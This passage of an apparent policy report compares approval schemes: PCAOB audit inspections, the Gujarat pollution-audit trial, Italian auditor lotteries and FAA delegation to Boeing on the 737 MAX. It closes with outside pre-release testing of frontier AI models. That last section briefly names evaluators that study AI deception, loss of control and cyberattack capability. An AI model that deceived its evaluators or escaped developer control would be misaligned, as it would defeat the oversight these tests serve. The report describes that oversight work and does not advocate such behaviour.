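The House of Representatives included a plan to eliminate the PCAOB in its 2025 tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the plan. The SEC then remade the board. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025 and that fines for the year fell by half to about $17.6 million. Cornerstone Research counts 28 completed cases over audit work in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards.

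Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at Ernst & Young (EY), became chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in February 2026. By June he had plans to overhaul inspections. The board had also proposed scrapping several rules from 2024, including one that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, the PCAOB said it would close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The PCAOB is still operating, and in November it divided its enforcement staff into five new units, including one for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

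In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, questions the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20% to 8%. EY's rate went from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% and then 5%. Kramer puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the four firms had kept improving at their recent pace, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

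Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, while this year's were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither regulator has announced whether they recused themselves. One large law firm has told auditors that "there has never been a better time" to challenge findings.

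Some evidence suggests that the rates did not fall as a favour to the Big Four. Before Logothetis arrived, the acting chair told Thomson Reuters (2025) that he was certain the rates were coming down again. The rate for other US firms with more than 100 listed clients fell from 52% to 18%, a much larger drop than the Big Four's, and these firms have far less political influence. The change looks more general, and could reflect either better audits or gentler inspections. But the two smaller global networks still had rates of about a third, according to Flook (2026), and nobody has published evidence that would show how much each contributed. Logothetis says his staff are trying to find out what produced the results.

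The Big Four's deficiency rate has moved sharply before, from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. A government that wants to know whether approvers are improving needs their inspector to apply the same standards each year, and the PCAOB itself cautions that its results aren't necessarily comparable from one year to the next. The public can't see the draft reports, but a company's audit committee can ask its auditor which findings were dropped from the final version, and the law doesn't stop the auditor from answering.

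## The Gujarat experiment that changed who paid the auditor

The strongest test so far of the client-pays model is a randomised trial that Duflo and other economists ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They let some plants choose and pay their own auditors and assigned auditors to others by lottery. A second team then repeated some of the measurements in both groups. Most of the evidence on ratings and company audits, by contrast, comes from comparing firms, agencies or countries that differed in many ways.

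### The old audit scheme

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996, after farmers sued the state for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured what came out of its chimneys and drains. The auditor reported once a year to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Engineering colleges audited the dirtiest class of plants, and private firms audited the next class, the one in the trial.

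On paper, the safeguards were strict. Each audit team needed four members with degrees in chemistry, biology, and chemical and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification, and its reports for other plants would become void. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

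The three-year limit was stricter than the rule Congress set for American audit firms, which only have to change the partner in charge. It did little good in Gujarat, probably because the plant also chose the next auditor.

The clearest sign of failure was the price. Auditors and plants told the researchers that 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300) would buy a report. Among the trial plants that stayed in the old system and disclosed their price, the average was about 24,000 rupees. But the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

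Neither industry nor the board thought the scheme worked. Industry went to court to have it abolished and lost, after complaining that the board never acted on the reports. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review because it thought they were too inaccurate to act on.

### How the trial worked

The trial covered all 473 plants that the researchers judged eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them into a reformed system and left the other 240, the control group, in the old one. The reform had four parts:

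- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. They had raised the money for the study, so the plants paid nothing.
- They had engineering colleges back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about the 20% but not which visits it would be. The colleges' staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
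- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, which they judged from the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Random assignment stopped clients from switching auditors, and the back-checks made it more likely that a false report would be caught.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The researchers didn't warn the auditors, send the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. These visits let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

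### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported far more readings within the legal limits than the back-checks showed. The table gives approximate shares for all pollutants, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
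| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The often-quoted finding that 29% of audits falsely reported compliance comes from the 29-point gap. The 29% is strictly a share of pollutant readings, and each audit contains several. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, so auditors were hiding about two-thirds of violations. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

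The control-group auditors' readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys look invented. Of these readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Under the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some auditors probably kept making up numbers.

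Part of the gap could be innocent, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But this can't explain most of it, because plants in the reformed system had at least as much reason to clean up for the auditor's visit, and their gap was much smaller. Ordinary day-to-day variation can't explain it either, since it would make auditors' readings too high about as often as too low.

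The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest firms. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed system. Comparing each reading with its back-check gave a weaker same-firm estimate that was not statistically significant, but there were far fewer of these pairs. In Gujarat, a firm's honesty depended on which system it was working under, whereas Easterbrook's argument treats honesty as something a firm maintains everywhere to protect its name.

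### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average.

One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen waste water will take from a river. Among plants whose waste water got no further treatment, back-checks of this pollutant averaged 191 milligrams per litre. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings spread around their average, was 203 because a few plants were far dirtier than the rest. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That is more than the legal limit of 30, but a plant that started at the average would still be at 148 and breaking the law.

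That helps to explain why the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings also enlarge the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

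The dirtiest plants risked the most from an accurate audit report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found one above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could let its auditor report accurately and expect no more than a letter or a citation.

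The team also tested extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), their report to the non-profit that funded the work, gives preliminary results for plants inspected about four times a year instead of twice. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. This is weak evidence that audits beat inspections, since the two effects may not really differ. But the results suggest the extra visits were an expensive way to clean up a few plants, as a grant summary on Grantome also concludes.

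About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year. Some had closed or weren't really eligible, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty control plants avoided auditing. Assigning the auditor doesn't help if a client can skip the audit and risk the penalty.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial changed four things together because the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately, so it can't show what any one of them did. The researchers also argue that some parts would fail alone. If the pool paid the fee but plants still picked the auditor, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency. Back-checks alone would leave the same problem. If the researchers assigned auditors but let plants bargain over the fee, the fee might not cover the cost of the work. If the fee were generous but there were no checks, auditors could be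 paid more and still invent numbers.

So the trial doesn't show that having someone other than the client pay the auditor is sufficient, or even necessary. An assigned auditor might behave the same way if the client had to pay a fixed fee regardless of the findings.

Of the reform's four parts, the accuracy bonus has the best evidence on its individual effect, because it began a year after the others. Auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution than the control group from the start of the trial, so the first three parts had some effect without the bonus. Their readings then drifted down during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, the readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group's, which suggests that auditors quickly became more careful.

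But other things changed at the same time. The researchers had just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings and had assigned auditors again for the new year. Auditors could have been reacting to the feedback as well as the money.

The bonus was also probably too small to explain the auditors' honesty on its own. By the researchers' estimates, an auditor who took the samples properly spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant than one who didn't, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would therefore have done better by inventing readings and accepting the lowest rate. Auditors presumably also feared losing future work or their certification after bad back-checks, though the researchers had announced no such penalty in the first year. Some may have preferred to do the job properly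 once the pay covered the expense and no client was choosing them for a lenient report.

There is a little direct evidence that the back-checks made reporting more accurate. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a control plant reported more accurately at other control plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. The researchers call this tentative.

### Assignment without the rest of the package

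The closest thing to a large test of random assignment alone comes from Italy. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their accounts, and until 2011 mayors could choose them. A national reform replaced the mayor's choice with a lottery, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns still waiting.

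Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards, both figures were about 1%. Towns with assigned auditors spent 9% more on repaying debt, and their net budget surpluses rose by 8%. They did this without cutting spending. They collected over 20% more property tax, mainly by finding properties that had been escaping it. The improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still have been reappointed. This fits the idea that the prospect of future business, more than the current fee, makes an approver lenient.

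The Italian lottery also brought in thousands of new auditors and set experience requirements for larger towns, so it didn't test assignment alone. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the lottery picked a newcomer. Larger towns could draw only from existing auditors, but they improved too. Vannutelli also measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of auditors' reports, and a tough auditor isn't always accurate.

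The reform proved hard to defend politically. In December 2019, large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Critics could reasonably say that Gujarat's old system was too weak a comparison. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called it a "straw-man" and doubted that a long, expensive trial was needed to show that independent auditors do better than auditors picked and paid by the polluter. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small building works such as schools. The blogger thought the trial was valuable mainly because it gave reformers inside the board the evidence to overcome resistance.

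The criticism is fair about the size of the effect. Where an audit costs less than its laboratory tests, there is a lot of room for improvement, and the same reform would probably achieve less among auditors who already do most of the work. But it's less obvious that the result was predictable, since regulators around the world have kept the client-pays model through decades of complaints about it.

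For other industries, Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business, as with company accounts. They also think reputation may work better where a few big firms dominate, but say recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight. In Gujarat, separate work by the same team found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

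Several features of the trial made the reform easier than it would be elsewhere. Most of the plants were textile factories, so nearly any certified firm could audit nearly any plant. Fees near the top of the market attracted more auditors than the researchers needed, whereas a compulsory scheme would also have to use reluctant auditors. Back-checkers could also repeat an auditor's measurement with the same equipment, which isn't possible with a forecast that a bond will be repaid in ten years.

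The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They put the extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved three changes in 2012: random assignment, fixed fees, and rechecks of auditors' work by academic experts. The High Court, which had created the scheme, also had to approve the changes, and that took until January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports that the board planned to continue random assignment for 2020–21.

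The rechecks of auditors' work did not happen. J-PAL's 2015 press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said the new guidelines required them. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the trial's funder, 3ie, found that the board's officials were still scrutinising the reports themselves instead of sending experts back to the plants. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suspects the reason was a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

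Back-checks were probably the worst part to leave out. Without them, an assigned auditor can save money by skipping the sampling, with little risk of being caught, and a plant can still offer the auditor a bribe. Officials reading the report have no independent measurement to compare it with.

It's also unclear who pays the auditors. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed cost for their audits, while the Grantome summary describes central payment of all third-party audits. Both could be true if plants pay the board and the board pays the auditors. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures on audit accuracy since 2015, so the evidence for the statewide version comes from a trial of a stronger reform.

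### Other states and the national rules of 2025

Odisha, a state in eastern India, designed a scheme close to the one in the trial. Under an order by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board would pick auditors at random and pay them itself, and plants would pay the board a set fee, 25,000 rupees a year for the larger ones. In return, the plants, which were in a medium-risk category, would be exempt from routine inspections. That would have been risky, because the Gujarat trial tested better audits alongside the regulator's inspections, not as a replacement for them.

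Odisha never put its scheme into practice, according to 3ie. Andhra Pradesh consulted on a similar one but didn't adopt it. As of 2019, both states only required plants to certify their own compliance once a year. Neither state had existing auditors to reform or a court order requiring it to create a body of them.

In August 2025, India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules, which set up a national register of auditors who can inspect projects for compliance with environmental law (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random. Auditors can't audit a project if they have a financial interest in it or have done other work for it, and the government can ban them for falsifying data.

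The rules are weaker on the rest of the package. They leave audit fees to later guidelines, so they don't settle whether the client will pay the auditor directly. They provide for an agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't require it to repeat any of their measurements. One clause also lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the client) among an auditor's tasks, which could undermine random assignment if clients can use audits they commissioned themselves to satisfy a regulator.

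If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students, argues that this strips private audits of authority and leaves the final decision to another opaque decision-maker. An official's visit could work as a back-check if the government chose plants at random and arrived unannounced, but the rules don't require that. The students also object that audit reports need not be public. The Gujarat trial worked without publication because the regulator was ready to punish the worst plants. Where a regulator is less willing to act, neighbours who could read the reports might put pressure on it.

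In June 2026, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said the government had developed a complete process and rules for third-party audits. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) describes these audits as mandatory for industries. India is therefore extending random assignment from Gujarat to the whole country, but it has not yet committed to the back-checks that Gujarat left out.

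## Aircraft approval by the manufacturer's own staff

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new design. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's engineers make most of the necessary decisions on its behalf, which is called *delegation*. These engineers' only client is their employer, whereas Gujarat's auditors worked for outside firms, even when the plant chose and paid them. The in-house safety teams that AI companies promised in 2026 will also have their employer as their only client.

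### How delegation works

The FAA approves a new design by issuing a *type certificate*. The manufacturer has to show that each part of the aircraft meets the safety rules, and someone acting for the FAA then has to make a *finding* that it does. Private engineers have made some of these findings for more than 50 years, because the FAA has too few staff to make them all and the people who best understand a new flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries use similar arrangements.

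Most of the public evidence about delegation at Boeing comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The investigation covered only Boeing's delegated staff, so in-house approvers at other manufacturers may behave better or worse.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005, it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which was fully running by 2009. The FAA now delegates to the company, which selects and manages the people who make the compliance findings. Boeing had about 1,500 of these people, then called *authorised representatives*, while it was developing the 737 MAX. They communicated with the FAA's engineers through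 Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer.

The FAA office that oversaw this work had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. That figure counts all tasks equally, so the FAA could still have kept all the safety-critical ones, but on the 737 MAX it delegated some of them.

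### MCAS

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was raised steeply, because engine thrust could push the nose up further, towards a *stall*, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column also did not give the smooth resistance that FAA rules require.

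Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the MAX handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it used only one sensor at a time, although every MAX had two.

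Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, a group of employees recorded their worry that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorised representative approved the plan.

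Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and that over many years it had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about the system and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes as a new system. It complained about how Boeing described MCAS, and above all about the redesign.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers approved the redesign that made MCAS much more powerful. At 11:16 that day, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the change. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

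The FAA's test pilots saw the new version during test flights, as Boeing has pointed out, but they didn't tell the colleagues who dealt with pilot training or the office that oversaw delegation. Boeing didn't update the certification plans either, and the people who most needed to know about the change found out after the first crash.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more certification work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (nearly nine-tenths) by November 2016, according to a June 2020 timeline from the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the House committee.

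The FAA originally kept responsibility for approving the two safety analyses most important to MCAS. In December 2016, it accepted Boeing's draft of one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected a version of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the MAX on 8 March. During certification, the FAA wrote 88 *issue papers*, which it uses to work through particular features of an aircraft, and none was specifically about MCAS.

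### The crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 showed the nose far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to pull it up, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another bad reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

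Maintenance and reporting errors contributed to the Lion Air crash, along with Boeing's software. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft the day before, and investigators found that the photographs offered as proof of the repair showed a different aeroplane. The same fault appeared on the next flight, and the crew survived because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 had no warning. But designers have to expect that sensors will fail and crews will leave things out of the log, and in 2016 at least one Boeing engineer had described almost exactly what would happen.

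### Pressure on the in-house approvers

That engineer was replying to a question about a test flight on which MCAS had kept activating and the pilot had struggled to trim the aircraft. The engineer doubted this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. An authorised representative had raised the repeated activation, and Boeing made minor adjustments. In December 2015, a representative had also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, a Boeing employee who advised representatives asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash.

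The in-house approvers noticed some serious problems but raised them with colleagues instead of the FAA. The House committee documented four cases in which approvers failed to act in the FAA's interests. In the most serious, several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and that the pilot had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in an internal document that it updated repeatedly between 2015 and 2018, but nobody gave it to the FAA. The committee conceded that not all four cases broke FAA rules, because no rule required approvers to pass on concerns like these.

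It is hard to tell from the emails whether the representatives feared their managers or simply believed their colleagues. Boeing's November 2016 survey, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, suggests that fear played at least some part. Among representatives who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX told the committee they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

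The committee's summary of the survey doesn't give the number of replies, and it refers sometimes to pressure people had experienced and sometimes to pressure they thought possible. But the FAA had its own concerns, and in November 2018 it opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on its representatives, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash. It sent two more letters of investigation over the next 16 months.

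An in-house approver who refuses a bad item risks their salary, a promotion and their colleagues' goodwill, whereas an outside approver risks losing a client. The company also chooses and manages its in-house approvers, so it doesn't need to shop around for a lenient one.

The employer's pay can't be the whole explanation, though, since companies also employed many of the engineers the FAA appointed under the old system. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old approvers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that who appoints and can dismiss an approver matters as well as who pays. The FAA can remove an approver but rarely does. In one case under the old system, it refused a renewal more than three years after its first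 concerns.

### The FAA's loss of information

If Boeing's representatives had all been completely independent, they might have told the FAA about the simulator test. But an outsider who had only Boeing's paperwork would probably have missed the danger. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it was linked to other systems.

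The FAA's engineers were independent of Boeing but didn't know enough to question its findings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, thought engineers who knew the details of MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper. It thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

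Delegation makes this kind of ignorance more likely. Engineers learn from reviewing a design in detail, so a regulator that delegates the review loses the chance to learn from it. The panel wrote that the FAA's engineers on the MAX "may not have had the technical insight, due to lack of involvement". It counted two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new and inexperienced. A regulator in this position has less and less basis for refusing to delegate the next task.

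The FAA's checks on Boeing's approvers were also weak. In 2015, the inspector general found that the agency lacked a good way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegation, and that its inspections often produced minor findings such as paperwork errors. The same year, the FAA began to favour counselling and training over fines, and by 2019 its certification office took 90% fewer enforcement actions than in 2012. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

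Better information might not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled engineers who had it. On 22 February 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused to let the company remove copper foil that protected the wings of the 787, another Boeing airliner, from lightning. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. The FAA's head of aviation safety saw nothing wrong with this, because the company would have borne the loss if the agency had rejected the change. One FAA official thought the finished wings were a way to pressure managers to agree.

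A survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020 found similar complaints. In the certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy people may have been more likely to reply.

### What the certificate covered

The MAX received an amended version of the older 737's certificate, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. If that is right, the MAX resembles the Blackmore brochures, which apparently met the standard the approver had to apply but did not protect the people who relied on it.

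People disagree about whether a new certificate would have helped. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary consulted a wide range of experts and reported that they all thought a new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have brought in decades of later safety rules, including rules on crew alerts. The engineer seems right about the rules, but it is less certain that they would have led anyone to question MCAS, since most of the FAA knew so little about it.

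### The case for keeping delegation

Aviation became very safe while company employees were making many of the findings. In August 2018, the FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights. No other scheme in this report has a comparable record.

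The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safe, because pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and crash investigators also deserve credit. The record also leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had approved the design. And many of the aircraft in service during those years were designed before the ODA programme began. The House committee thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

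The practical argument for delegation is stronger. To replace 1,500 representatives with its own staff, the FAA would need more than 30 times as many people as it had overseeing Boeing, and it would have to recruit many of them from the industry. Even if most of the representatives did this work part-time, the agency would need hundreds of new engineers. Defenders of delegation are probably right that the FAA can't do without it, but that doesn't settle who should appoint the approvers, what they must report, or which findings the FAA should make itself.

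### The 2020 law

Congress changed all three in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's team of approvers. Managers may not interfere with these approvers' work, and companies may not stop them from talking to the FAA. Manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. The FAA can't delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

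These rules address both causes of the MAX failure, but the approvers still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel required by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its approvers had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against them, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General published *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, though the agency had dealt with many of the deficiencies. According to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the inspector general still concluded that "much work remains"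 and doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem among Boeing's approvers. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

### How much Boeing has got back

Besides approving designs, Boeing's staff used to issue the *airworthiness certificate* that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production faults. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month. The limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

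Boeing gradually regained the authority to issue the certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft (FAA, 2025). They made similar findings about production quality. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has issued the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for faults earlier in production.

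The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and few other regulators have compared approvers with their own staff in this way before handing work back to them. But it was not a true back-check, because the two sides inspected different aircraft. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA would compare the results, which gave them good reason to be careful. The FAA will therefore need to keep checking now that Boeing does all the work. The test did not cover design approval, which is where the MAX went wrong.

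The FAA has kept more of the design work. It approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely behaviour, and had required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. The largest version, the MAX 10, followed in October (Holloway (2026), *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*). Boeing still has its ODA, which the FAA renewed in May 2025 for three years. The FAA's statement on the MAX 7 doesn't give the number of findings Boeing's own staff made, so nobody can compare it with the 79 of 91 tasks on the original MAX.

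## Outside testing of frontier AI models before release

An American AI company can release a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, without any outsider's approval, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's certificate before it could sell the 737 MAX. Outside *evaluators* test some of these models before release, but they only report what they find, and the company decides what to do about it.

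*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys outside testing of frontier models as of January 2026. Several of its authors work for evaluators, so they know about arrangements that the public can't see, but they also have an interest in better access for evaluators.

### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what *AI agents*, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. Other private evaluators include Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception, SecureBio, on biological risks, and Irregular, on security. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20, and thought the whole field, including government bodies, probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on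 frontier AI.

The largest government body testing frontier models is the UK AI Security Institute, which reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Governments publish little about such tests, though the British institute publishes more than most. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defences.

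Several evaluators may test the same model. A company describes its testing of a model in a document called a *system card*. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on work by the UK institute, Apollo Research and the firm Andon Labs. Each evaluator covers its own speciality, and nobody outside the company is responsible for the whole evaluation. Tuch's warning about gaps between gatekeepers probably applies here.

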